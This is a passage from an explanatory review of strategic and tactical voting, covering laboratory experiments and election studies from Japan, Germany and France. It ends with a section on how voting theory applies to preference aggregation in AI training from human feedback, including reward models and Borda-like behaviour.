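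Granic suggests that societies that keep plurality elections could use approval or Borda for their opinion polls. This would help voters notice a widely acceptable candidate whom few people rank first. Participants in the earlier experiment answered Borda polls dishonestly, which is a reason for caution, although people might have less reason to do so when the election itself uses plurality.

### What groups learn by voting again

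With repetition, uninformed voters in Granic's plurality elections learned to stop B from winning sooner than they learned to unite behind D. The median uninformed group elected B 88 per cent of the time in the first two elections of a series and never in the last two. But D won only 38 per cent of the uninformed groups' final elections in the last series, compared with 75 per cent in the informed groups.

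Experience helped in the 1996 experiment too. With polls, all six of Blue's outright wins under plurality came early in a series, five of them in the first two elections. A group that votes only once doesn't get this practice, so the averages over eight elections probably make strategic plurality voting look better than it would be in a single vote.

Voting can also be repeated by letting people revise their votes before the result counts, as in models of iterative voting. Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, tested this online with groups of three, five and seven people, who voted by plurality among three options. The starting votes were honest, and participants then took turns keeping or changing their vote. They could see everyone's current vote but not the others' preferences.

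Depending on group size, 75 to 89 per cent of games settled, almost always at a Nash equilibrium. A few participants seemed to vote at random, and others always voted for their favourite. The rest switched their vote about 60 per cent of the time when they could gain immediately by doing so, and usually kept their vote when they could not. The models assume that voters always switch when they can gain, so they describe these participants only roughly.

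The candidate who would have won an honest plurality vote still won about half of the games. When the Condorcet winner was a different candidate, the group chose the Condorcet winner more often than the honest plurality winner. This supports the claim that repeated vote changes help the Condorcet winner, but only in groups small enough for one vote to matter.

### Knowing people's preferences and seeing their votes

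Information helped plurality voters defeat an option most of them disliked, but in a small Borda committee it can help one member overrule the others. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied three-member committees in which one member had information the others lacked.

The informed member's true ranking was W over X over Y over Z. The second member ranked X over W over Y over Z, and the third ranked Y over X over W over Z. First through fourth place earned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The table shows what happens if the other two vote honestly.

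| Informed member's ballot | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: W, X, Y, Z | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Burying X: W, Z, Y, X | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Playing safe: X, W, Y, Z | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Burying X makes the informed member's favourite win, but only by one point. If the second member swapped W and Y on his ballot, Y would win. She would gain 5 units of payment if burying worked, and lose 6 if it made Y win.

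When informed members knew the others' preferences but not their votes, only 11 to 17 per cent (across two versions of the payoffs) cast a ballot that would have elected W if the others voted honestly. Nearly half put X first, giving up on their favourite to secure their second choice. When they could see the others' votes, they misreported in about half of the cases where doing so would have got them a better result.

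X is the Condorcet winner here, and the experimenters set the payments so that the group earned the same total from X as from W. A member who misreports successfully therefore gains money at the other two members' expense, and the group's total doesn't change. Uncertainty helped the Condorcet winner in these committees, but in Granic's plurality elections it kept voters from identifying which option that was.

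The results also qualify the simulations by Ianovski and colleagues, which assume a single manipulator who knows every ballot and always casts the best reply. In the laboratory, people with that knowledge used it only about half the time. Kube and Puppe regard this rate as an upper limit for more complicated real situations. That seems too strong, since a committee member with much more at stake than a few euros might try harder.

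### Rules that are hard to vote strategically under

People who misreport their preferences can also fail to find the ballot that serves them best. In *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, Bassi (2015) compared plurality, approval and Borda, using a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about others' choices. Participants voted honestly most often under plurality. They also cast their best ballot most often under plurality, which is possible because an honest ballot is often the best one. Under Borda, they departed furthest from their true preferences without finding the best ballot, and approval was in between.

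Advocates of instant-runoff voting often say it is too complicated to manipulate, so people will rank the candidates honestly. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, tested this claim by having the same people vote under instant-runoff and Borda. Participants first had to pass a test on how each rule worked, and they saw the votes of computerised voters before casting their own, so the only difficulty was working out which ballot would serve them best.

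Participants found the best ballot less often under instant-runoff than under Borda, as the advocates would expect. They also voted honestly more often under instant-runoff, but honest ballots were still rare. Many participants used rules of thumb, such as swapping their top two candidates or copying the computerised voters' rankings. Adding a fourth candidate made the best ballot harder to find under both rules.

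These rules of thumb cost participants money. They earned less under instant-runoff than under Borda, and more than half of the difference came from how they voted. They would have earned more in the instant-runoff elections if they had submitted the ballots they cast under Borda. Practice improved their results under Borda but not under instant-runoff. Instant-runoff divided the earnings more equally.

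People may misreport even when it doesn't help them, so ballots may not be honest under instant-runoff, even though Green-Armytage found that it offers few opportunities to gain by misreporting. Because the other voters in the laboratory experiment were computerised, it shows how much such ballots hurt the person casting them, but not how they would affect a real group.

### Larger electorates

In a large electorate, one vote almost never decides the result, so people might not bother to vote strategically. Tal and colleagues tested this by placing a single participant in a plurality election with 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters. The participant saw a poll, and the computer drew the other votes at random in proportion to the poll results. Even with 103 voters, the participant's chance of making or breaking a tie was around 1 per cent or less.

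People still compromised. The researchers again excluded those who seemed to vote at random or always voted honestly. In the electorate of 1,009, 73 per cent of the remaining voters abandoned a favourite who was last in the poll if their second choice was leading, and 64 per cent did so if their second choice was the runner-up. The results were very similar for the other two electorate sizes, and the candidates' order in the poll mattered much more than the gaps between them. This fits the theory of local dominance, in which voters abandon a weak candidate without being sure that their vote will count.

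Some participants whose favourite was running second also voted for the leader instead, although this could only lower their expected earnings. The researchers call this herding. A poll can therefore strengthen the front-runner even when that candidate isn't a useful compromise for the people switching.

Unlike that study, *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) had participants vote with one another. The 5,820 participants voted in groups of 6, 30 and 1,200. They all knew their group's payoffs but saw no results between elections.

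In the simplest version, each group of six voters had three camps of two. Each camp had an option that gave its own members 95 points and the other voters 55 or 45. A fourth option gave everybody 65 points and would beat each of the others head to head. If everyone voted honestly, this option would never win under plurality and would always win under Borda. In the experiment, it won 39 per cent of elections under plurality, 74 per cent under approval and 97 per cent under Borda.

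Other versions offered two compromises. One paid everybody equally, and the other paid more in total but divided it less equally. The two elections with 1,200 voters used this design, and under plurality the compromises split the vote.

| Which compromise voters favour | Votes for the equal option | Votes for the higher-total option | Most votes the winner can have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps gain from the higher-total option | 196 | 188 | 290 |
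| One camp gains from the higher-total option | 249 | 98 | 303 |

In both elections, a camp's own option won under plurality, although the two compromises together had more votes than the winner. Under approval and Borda, a compromise won both times. Enough plurality voters were willing to compromise for a compromise to win, but they had no poll to show them which one to support. The last column is calculated from the lowest number of votes that any camp's option received.

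Unequal camps made plurality even less favourable to compromise. When groups of 30 divided into camps of 8, 9 and 13, or 9, 8 and 13, one camp's own option, rather than the compromise, won about nine out of ten plurality elections. A fairly small number of compromise votes can overtake equal camps, but here the largest camp started four votes ahead of the next, so its opponents had to coordinate better.

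### The limits of assigned preferences

People may care about more than the money they are paid. To check this, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier asked participants to rank the options and told them that one person's ranking, picked at random, would decide the result, so nobody could gain by lying. In the groups of six, 11 to 13 per cent of participants at least once ranked the equal option above the one that paid them most, and 10 to 17 per cent did so for the option with the higher total. Some votes that look like strategic compromises were therefore probably honest. However, the overall level of honest voting was usually similar whether the researchers judged it by the payments or by these rankings.

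A laboratory can also produce misreporting that would not happen elsewhere. About a quarter of the uninformed members in Kube and Puppe's committees voted dishonestly, although they knew nothing about the others that could make it worthwhile. They did so just as often when nobody had any extra information, so they were not defending themselves against an informed member. Their questionnaire answers suggested that some people, having gone to the trouble of taking part, wanted to do more than report their true preferences.

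A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the preferences. In both divided-majority experiments, honest plurality voting elects the Condorcet loser, so strategic voting can improve the result considerably. In Granic's experiment, honest Borda voting elects the best option, so misreporting can only lower welfare. These choices are reasonable for studying how people respond to a known problem, but they partly determine whether misreporting helps or hurts. The experiments can't show how often real groups have such preferences.

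The size of the effect can also depend on the chosen payoffs. In the 1996 experiment, a win for Orange or Green was worth $14.80 to the whole group and a win for Blue was worth $13.80. Defeating Blue, the Condorcet loser, raised total welfare by only about 7 per cent, even though it changed the result for everyone.

Most of these voters also had unusually good information. Participants often saw an exact table of everyone's preferences, and some voted on the same options with the same people eight times within an hour. Granic's uninformed groups are closer to a real public in this respect, but each had only seven members with fixed preferences, and no campaign or party tried to influence them.

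## How common tactical voting is and whether it changes who wins

In real elections, researchers see only vote totals and survey answers, so they have to infer what voters wanted. Estimates of tactical voting, the usual name for strategic voting in public elections, range from about 3 to about 85 per cent of voters.

Much of that spread arises because studies count different things. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish strategic voters from misaligned votes. A strategic voter considers which races her vote could decide, and would vote for someone other than her favourite if she expected a better result from doing so. A misaligned vote is a vote actually cast for a candidate other than the voter's favourite.

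Suppose everyone in the hundred-voter example is strategic and expects a close race between A and C. A's 35 supporters and C's 40 supporters still vote for their favourites. Only B's 25 supporters switch, so 25 per cent of the votes are misaligned even though every voter is strategic. Only misaligned votes can change the result, so we can infer little about how much misreporting affects an election from a high share of strategic voters.

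Not every insincere vote is strategic. In an experiment, Meffert (2011) found that the theory of strategic voting explained only a small number of voters' choices, and that other factors explained most insincere votes.

### What surveys can measure

The simplest way to measure tactical voting is to ask people whom they preferred and whom they voted for. Earlier studies, many of them based on surveys, estimated that between 3 and 17 per cent of votes were misaligned, meaning they went to a candidate other than the voter's favourite.

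Survey respondents may misreport either their vote or their preference. Pons and Tricaud (2018), in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, explain that some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner, which makes tactical voting look more common than it is. Others may change their stated preference to match their vote, which hides tactical voting. The wording of the questions also affects the estimates. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, cites research in which estimates differed by up to a factor of seven depending on survey design.

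### Inferring preferences from Japanese election results

Kawai and Watanabe used official results from Japan's 2005 general election rather than surveys. They estimated that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent voted for a candidate other than their favourite.

The abstract does not make clear whether the second range is a percentage of all voters or of strategic voters. It describes a large fraction of voters as strategic and says "only a small fraction" of these deserted their favourite, which suggests the latter. The abstract of a 2010 draft uses the same wording, but Kawai and Watanabe (2010) give the range there as 2.4 to 5.5 per cent of all voters, or 3.0 to 7.3 per cent of strategic voters. The published range is therefore probably also a share of all voters, though it is small on either reading.

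The 2010 draft, which describes the method in detail, covers 175 districts with an average of about nine municipalities each. The method first infers preferences by comparing municipalities within a district, where voters choose among the same candidates and are assumed to have the same beliefs about which races are close. If municipalities with older residents vote more for one party than those with younger residents, age probably affects how much people like that party. The model assumes only that nobody votes for her least favourite candidate.

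The second step compares similar municipalities in different districts. Suppose one liberal town is in a liberal district and another is in a conservative district, and both districts have a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everybody votes honestly, the towns should vote alike. If the town in the conservative district votes more for the centrist, its liberals' behavior suggests that they expect their own candidate to lose and are voting for the centrist instead. Because nobody can observe voters' beliefs, many combinations of beliefs and strategic voting fit the data, so the method gives ranges instead of single figures.

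The towns could also differ for other reasons. The draft's model accounts for a candidate's party, political experience and home town, and for random differences between municipalities. But if a candidate is popular throughout a district for a reason missing from the data, the model can count that popularity as strategic voting.

### How a few votes could move many seats

The 2010 draft also estimates what would have happened if everyone had voted honestly under the same plurality rule. The main contenders were the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ). The vote shares below are averages over the districts where each party stood.

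| Party | Actual vote share (%) | Honest vote share (%) | Actual seats | Seats with honest voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDP | 49.7 | 42.6–45.7 | 131 | 86–111 |
| DPJ | 38.4 | 40.6–43.8 | 35 | 52–75 |
| Former LDP members | 35.0 | 33.9–38.8 | 9 | 11–18 |
| Communists | 7.7 | 8.4–10.2 | 0 | 0 |

The LDP would have lost 20 to 45 of the 175 seats, and the DPJ would have gained 17 to 40. Kawai and Watanabe explain that a few misaligned votes can have a large effect because winning margins are often small. The published version used a revised model, but Spenkuch reports that it also found a significant effect on seats.

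Most of the votes that the LDP loses in this calculation go to the DPJ, which is puzzling because tactical voters are supposed to abandon candidates who can't win. In most of these districts the only other candidate was a much weaker Communist, so the DPJ was nearly always in the top two. Its supporters had no strategic reason to vote for the LDP unless they feared a Communist victory.

The model allows for such fears because voters may think a race between first and third as likely as one between first and second, though not more likely. It seems implausible that voters thought the two equally likely when the Communists averaged under 8 per cent of the vote. The upper estimate of the LDP's loss, about 7 percentage points, also exceeds the draft's upper estimate of all misaligned votes, 5.5 per cent. The seat figures are weak evidence about which party gained, though they are good evidence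 that small shifts can matter in close districts.

### German voters with two votes

Researchers can infer preferences more directly in Germany, because each voter casts two votes at once. The list vote goes to a party. In the elections Spenkuch studied, it largely determined how many seats each party got, roughly in proportion to its votes, so most people had reason to cast it honestly. The candidate vote elects a local representative by plurality, so supporters of a weak candidate have reason to switch to a stronger one.

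Spenkuch compared the two votes across precincts, the smallest areas for which officials count ballots, in the federal elections of 2005 and 2009. Suppose a party whose local candidate has no chance of winning gets 10 per cent of the list vote in one precinct and 20 per cent in another. The candidate's share should also be about 10 points higher in the second precinct if all the party's supporters vote honestly, and no higher if they all vote strategically. The actual difference was about 6.5 points, which implies that roughly 35 per cent of voters abandon a favourite who has no chance.

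Researchers can't be sure which candidates voters considered hopeless, so Spenkuch tried more than 25 other definitions, which gave estimates from 28 to 41 per cent. Voters deserted hopeless candidates more often when a candidate from a likely coalition partner was still in contention, and more often in 2005, when the stakes seemed unusually high. Both patterns suggest that voters were trying to affect the result. They did not desert candidates in second place, even those far behind, which is another reason to doubt the Japanese seat estimates.

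Separate evidence comes from a German district that voted after the rest of the country in 2005 because a candidate had died. Voters there already knew the other results, and a flaw in the electoral system meant that a party could gain a seat by getting fewer votes in the district. Spenkuch estimates in *Please don't vote for me* that at least 9 per cent of these voters behaved strategically.

These figures answer different questions, as the table shows.

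| Evidence | What it counts | Out of | Estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, many using surveys | Misaligned votes | All voters | 3–17 |
| Kawai and Watanabe | Strategic voters | All voters | 63.4–84.9 |
| Kawai and Watanabe | Misaligned votes | Probably all voters | 1.4–4.2 |
| Spenkuch, two votes | People who desert their favourite | Voters whose favourite can't win | About 35 |
| Spenkuch, by-election | Strategic voters | Voters in one district | At least 9 |

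The German figure of 35 per cent is compatible with a low rate of misaligned votes. If a fifth of voters prefer candidates who have no chance of winning, and 35 per cent of these voters vote for someone else, only 7 per cent of all votes are misaligned.

Spenkuch estimates that about one in ten German districts would have had a different winner if everyone had voted honestly. The effect on parties' seat totals was much smaller, because a party that gained from tactical votes in some districts lost from them in others. He calculated the effect on a hypothetical parliament made up of only the 299 district seats. In 2009, tactical voting would have changed the five main parties' seat shares by 2.4 percentage points on average, and no party's by more than 6. In 2005, no party's share would have changed by more than 1.3 points, although more people voted tactically that year.

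It may be misleading to speak of a fixed share of strategic voters. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, Spenkuch (2018) concludes that people do not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. He also finds that neither the standard theory of strategic voting nor the theory that people vote to express support can explain the main patterns in the German data. The same person may vote for her favourite in one election and for someone else in the next, depending on the stakes and the alternatives.

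### Which voters are more strategic

If some groups are better at tactical voting than others, they gain influence at the others' expense, much as well-informed families do in school admissions. Spenkuch compared German municipalities to look for such differences.

He found no significant difference between urban and rural areas or between men and women. The share of honest voters was almost 6 percentage points higher in municipalities with income tax revenue well above the average than in those well below it. Age seemed to matter most. The estimates imply that the share of strategic voters was about 24 points lower among people under 30, though this figure is imprecise. These comparisons are between places, so they can mislead about individuals. For example, richer towns might have more honest voters even if their richer residents are no more honest than their other residents.

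Spenkuch found a better test of whether people learn to vote tactically in German reunification. East Germans had almost no experience of free elections when they first voted in a unified Germany in December 1990, while West Germans had used nearly the same two-vote system since 1953. The strategic share was almost 16 points lower in the East in 1990, but the gap had disappeared by 2005. Incomes also converged over those years, but Spenkuch says they did so by far too little to explain the change. Experience therefore seems to help, which puts young people and other new voters at a disadvantage.

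### French runoffs with a third candidate

The German and Japanese studies examine the effects of tactical voting. Pons and Tricaud instead studied elections in which the vote split because too few people voted tactically.

French parliamentary and departmental elections usually have two rounds, a week apart. The top two candidates go through to the second round automatically. In the elections studied, a third candidate could also go through if at least 12.5 per cent of registered citizens had voted for her, which at average turnout is about 22 per cent of the votes cast for candidates. The candidate with the most votes in the second round wins.

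Pons and Tricaud compared races where the third candidate just missed the threshold with races where she just passed it. Whether a candidate gets 12.4 or 12.6 per cent is largely luck and depends partly on turnout, so the two sets of races should otherwise be alike on average. Comparing all three-candidate runoffs with all two-candidate runoffs would be misleading, because races with a strong third candidate differ from other races in many ways.

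The data cover 7,257 races from eight parliamentary elections between 1978 and 2012 and two departmental elections, in 2011 and 2015. Some qualified candidates withdrew before the second round, so the researchers adjusted for this to estimate the effect of a third candidate who actually ran.

The third candidate's presence raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.8 percentage points and lowered the top two candidates' combined share by 6.9 points. So roughly half of her support came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or cast a blank or spoiled ballot, and the rest from people who would have voted for one of the top two.

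The third candidate drew voters disproportionately from the leader closer to her politically. When she was to the right of both leaders, the nearer one lost 5.2 points and the farther one lost 2.5. When she was to the left of both, the nearer one lost 8.6 points and the farther one had no detectable loss.

To see whether this changed the winner, Pons and Tricaud looked at races where the third candidate was to the left or right of both leaders and her side had done worse in the first round than either of theirs. When the third candidate fell just below the threshold, the leader closer to her won about 66 per cent of the time. The third candidate's presence lowered that chance by 19.2 percentage points, so in about one race in five the closer leader lost when she would otherwise have won.

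This estimate has a standard error of 8.9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 37 points. Three of the four versions of the calculation gave statistically significant effects of 18 to 21 points, and the fourth gave 10 points, which was not significant.

Only 453 of the 7,257 French races had three candidates in the second round. If the estimate of a fifth applied to all of them, about 87 would have had a different winner, or just over 1 per cent of all races.

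### Why this is a cost of honest voting

When a third candidate runs, her supporters can avoid splitting the vote only by voting instead for the leading candidate closer to their views. If everyone who would have backed that leader in a two-candidate race had still done so, the leader would have won. The 19.2 points therefore reflect losses caused by honest votes, because too few people misreported their preferences.

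In the hundred-voter example, A loses in much the same way because of honest votes for B, but B would beat A head-to-head, so A is not the Condorcet winner. Pons and Tricaud call the defeated leader only the "likely" Condorcet winner. To justify this, they must claim that she would have beaten both the other leader and the third candidate in two-candidate races. Their comparison directly supports the first claim, but no race between her and the third candidate took place.

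Pons and Tricaud's argument for the second claim depends on where the candidates stand. In a typical case, the leaders are from the left and the right, and the third candidate is from the far right. The right-wing leader got more first-round votes than the far-right candidate, and left-wing voters would probably also prefer her to the far-right candidate. In other races in the data, left-wing voters with no candidate of their own tended to help the right against the far right, which supports this assumption. The argument would fail if the third candidate stood between the two leaders, as B does between A and C, so Pons and Tricaud leave such races out when they estimate the effect on the winner.

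### Why the third candidate's supporters do not switch

These voters had seen official first-round results a week earlier, which should be a better guide than the polls that helped groups coordinate in laboratory elections. A lack of information is therefore a less likely explanation for why they stayed with a candidate who couldn't win.

The leaders lost at least as many votes when the third candidate's side had trailed each of their sides by 10 points or more in the first round. The third candidate never finished first or second in those races near the threshold. The effect was no smaller in parliamentary elections, which get more attention, or in areas where people followed the news more.

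Voters were no more willing to compromise when the current race was close, which counts against the idea that they were trying to influence future elections or policies. Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people value expressing support for their favourite for its own sake.

This does not show that tactical voting was rare in these races. Some voters who preferred the third candidate may have voted for one of the leading candidates even when she ran, and the method can't distinguish them from voters who actually preferred that leading candidate.

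### Withdrawals by parties and candidates

Parties can prevent a split vote without any voter misreporting. In the French data, qualified third candidates withdrew in about 91 per cent of races near the threshold when one of the leaders shared their political orientation, usually because their parties had agreed on it. When neither leader did, the third candidate stayed in the race about 85 per cent of the time.

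When a candidate withdraws between rounds and leaves two others, her supporters can vote honestly for whichever of the two they prefer. A researcher who only compared the rounds might count these supporters as tactical voters, although they could no longer vote for their favourite.

A trailing candidate can lose supporters to tactical voting and then withdraw in the same campaign. In Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, Yitzhak Mordechai was running third behind Ehud Barak and Benjamin Netanyahu. *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* (Stephenson, Aldrich and Blais 2018) describes how some of his supporters moved to Barak because they thought Mordechai would lose. Mordechai withdrew the day before the vote, so his remaining supporters could no longer vote for him. Only the supporters who moved before he withdrew did so tactically.

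Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre (2019) argue in *Expressive voting and its costs*, a brief on the French research, that parties should make more agreements of this kind, since many voters will not compromise on their own. They point to the 2002 presidential election, in which 16 candidates stood in the first round. Several left-wing candidates split the left's vote, and the far-right leader Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the runoff with 16.9 per cent. Left-wing voters could also have prevented this by uniting behind the strongest left-wing candidate. Tactical voting matters less where parties coordinate well, so estimates from one country may not apply to another with different party alliances. The estimates from Japan, Germany and France also do not cover elections after 2015.

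### When a different winner is a better one

A change of winner does not by itself show whether tactical voting helped or harmed the group. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 41 support Y, 40 support X, and 19 support two other candidates who can't win. Of those 19, 11 prefer Y to X and 8 prefer X to Y. Y wins if everyone votes honestly, and would also beat X head to head by 52 to 48.

Now suppose 4 of the 8 switch to X, but only 2 of the 11 switch to Y. X wins 44 to 43, although a majority prefers Y. A study of the results might correctly report that tactical voting changed the winner, but the change left the majority worse off.

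Uneven switching of this kind is realistic, since German voters deserted their favourites more readily when they had an acceptable alternative. Such switching could also mean that X is the better choice by the utilitarian standard. Suppose the supporters of X and Y each value their own candidate 10 points above the other, the 8 value X 5 points above Y, and the 11 value Y only 1 point above X. Electing X rather than Y then raises total utility by 19 points. Election results don't record these values, so we can't use them to test whether Lehtinen's argument about strength of feeling holds in practice.

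The French results are easier to judge by majority preference, because the defeated candidate probably would have beaten each of the others one-on-one. But if people enjoy voting for their favourite, as Pons and Tricaud believe, those who compromise lose that enjoyment, and their estimate of changed winners doesn't include this loss. Only the voters who compromise bear it, while the result affects everyone.

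## Whether voting results carry over to feedback used in AI training

Voters choose from a fixed list of options, and an election usually produces one winner. Developers who train an AI system on human feedback also combine many people's preferences, but under different conditions. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several of the differences between voting and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table draws partly on that list and adds the likely effect of each difference on the harm from misreporting.

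| Feature | Typical election | Training on feedback | Likely effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Often plurality | Usually closer to Borda | More, because raters can bury |
| Information | Polls and past results | A few answers each, no totals | Less, except from organised groups |
| Result | One winner | A system that answers new requests | Smaller shifts that can spread further |
| Participants | Mostly the people affected | Sometimes a few paid raters | More weight each, but less motive |
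| Honest baseline | Fairly stable preferences | Ratings that are often unstable | Harder to establish |
| Honest majority | Outweighs a few false ballots | May not cover the same cases | More in some narrow cases |

### The voting rule inside a reward model

When raters compare answers in pairs, developers usually fit the reward model with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. It puts the chance that a rater prefers X to Y at

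1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

Standard preference learning treats everyone as having the same preferences plus some random error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people's preferences differ, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

This is because the best fit matches each answer's average win rate against the others, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose the hundred voters compare A, B and C as answers to a request.

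| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first answer (%) | Prediction of the fitted model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 65 | 60 |
| A against C | 60 | 55 |
| B against C | 60 | 65 |

The model is off by about 5 percentage points on every pair, but each answer's errors cancel out. B wins 62.5 per cent of its comparisons, A wins 47.5 per cent and C wins 40 per cent. These are their Borda totals of 125, 95 and 80, divided by 200.

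So the reassuring results about plurality don't apply here, because a rater can bury a rival in a way that a plurality voter can't. A supporter of A buries B by choosing C whenever she is shown B and C together, which gives C a win that would have gone to B. If 23 of A's 35 supporters did this, C would get the highest score, as in the Borda election. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport.

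Burying doesn't always make the result worse, though. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins under Borda with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green, although a majority ranks blue first. If two of blue's supporters choose green over red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins. This improves the result by Condorcet's standard but worsens it by average rank.

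### When the match with Borda breaks down

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and recent work identifies other exceptions.

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. B would still come first among the hundred voters, but 11 of A's supporters could create a three-way tie by choosing C over B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports Xiao and colleagues' finding that training also follows head-to-head majorities if a single person labels each comparison. The most relevant voting results in these cases are those for Condorcet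 rules, where burying is again the main danger.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, confirm that DPO follows Borda's order if everyone ranks all the answers and the starting system is equally likely to give each one. But DPO violates two conditions about what happens when another person joins, both of which a standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies. One is, roughly, that adding someone who ranks an answer first should not make that answer less likely. A person may therefore sometimes do better under DPO by staying away than by reporting honestly.

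None of these exceptions makes the rule resemble plurality.

### What honest feedback can already lose

Misreporting could improve a result only if honest reporting falls short of the best achievable one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that it can fall far short. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that training achieves. The raters in their model are honest but noisy. They choose the answer they prefer more reliably when the difference in utility is larger, and a parameter, β, measures how reliable they are.

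Suppose β is 5. A fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group chooses A over another answer 99 per cent of the time. The second group has only a weak preference, so it rejects A just 62 per cent of the time. Overall, every comparison comes out about even, so nobody could tell from the data that A has an average utility of 0.20 and each other answer only 0.08.

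With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. Nash learning, which looks for a system whose answers no alternative would beat on average, achieves this limit. For Borda-like training, Gölz and colleagues guarantee only the square of that figure, about 6.4. If the developer also keeps the system close to its starting behaviour, as is usual, the worst case for ordinary training grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee.

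These results show that honest reporting may lead to poor outcomes, but not that misreporting would improve them. They also suggest that information can be lost even when everyone reports honestly. In the example, the larger group's hesitation shows that its preferences are weak. If its members always chose the answer they liked even slightly better, the special answer would win only about 20 per cent of its comparisons, and the minority's strong preference would no longer affect the result.

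A system doesn't have to give everyone the same answer, however. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the result to systems that know which groups a user belongs to. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the paper's method and 1.28 with Nash learning. When groups get different answers, they have less to gain by outvoting each other. But the worst-case limit stays the same if group membership is unrelated to what people want.

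### What raters know

A rater gains nothing in a single comparison by choosing the answer she likes less. Lying can benefit her only by helping an answer outside that comparison, as when A's supporters prefer B to C but choose C to hurt B's chances against A. To do this deliberately, she has to know which other answers are in contention and how well they are doing.

Raters rarely know how others are rating, since there are normally no polls or running totals. Dai and Fleisig note that each rater also sees only a small subset of the possible answers. They therefore consider strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the result is a set of scores.

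People who give feedback without knowing one another's preferences also can't coordinate in the way that helped plurality voters defeat the Condorcet loser in laboratory elections. Coordination matters less under a Borda-like rule, which already takes second choices into account. In Granic's experiment, Borda groups did equally well whether or not they knew one another's preferences.

People who lack information may still misreport their preferences, though, as Kube and Puppe's committees showed. An organised group could also agree in advance to reject every answer of a certain kind. And if a developer releases a system, collects feedback and trains it again, users can see roughly what the last round produced and adjust their ratings.

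A dark horse seems less likely to win here than in a Borda election with few candidates. The developer decides which answers to pair, so the wins that raters take from a rival would usually be spread across many weak answers.

### A system that answers new requests

Training changes how likely the system is to give each answer. In the standard formula, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

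starting probability × e^(k × score),

where k measures how strongly the developer trains towards the scores. The table applies this to the hundred voters, with k = 1 and a starting system that gives A, B and C equally often.

| A's supporters who bury B | Borda winner | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 | B | 31 | 40 | 29 |
| 23 | C | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| 35 | C | 31 | 29 | 40 |

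Ten buriers don't change the winner of the Borda election, but they make the system give C, the Condorcet loser, more often. The 23rd burier changes the election's winner but hardly changes the system's behavior. In training, misreporting therefore starts to do harm with fewer buriers than in an election, but it does less harm at the number that would change the election's winner.

With stronger training, the system behaves more like an election. If k is 5, it gives B 85 per cent of the time when everyone is honest, and C 69 per cent of the time when all 35 bury B. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can turn small errors in the scores into large changes in behaviour. The starting system provides some protection, because an answer it almost never gives stays rare unless its score is much higher than the others'.

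A false report can also affect answers that nobody compared. A reward model has to score new answers to new requests, so it uses the same parameters for all of them, and changing one answer's score can change others. Sharing parameters can produce bad results even when everybody is honest. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) explains that a linear reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can't reproduce the Borda count in general. It also reports that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

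Near-duplicate answers cause a further problem because they work like extra candidates in a Borda election. A language model produces many rewordings of the same answer even when no one intends to manipulate the result. Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward fitting is sensitive to these duplicates, and that giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates can correct for this if the developer can measure similarity well. Without this correction, the effect of a report, whether honest or false, can depend on how many versions of an answer the raters saw.

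### When the raters are not the users

Most voters live under the government they help elect, but raters may be a small group of paid workers who never use the AI system. Dai and Fleisig note that raters don't always represent the wider population.

Someone with no stake in the result has little reason to misreport strategically, but may also have little reason to be careful. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic raters. A worker who follows the developer's guidelines instead of her own taste isn't misreporting strategically either, because she isn't trying to get a result she prefers.

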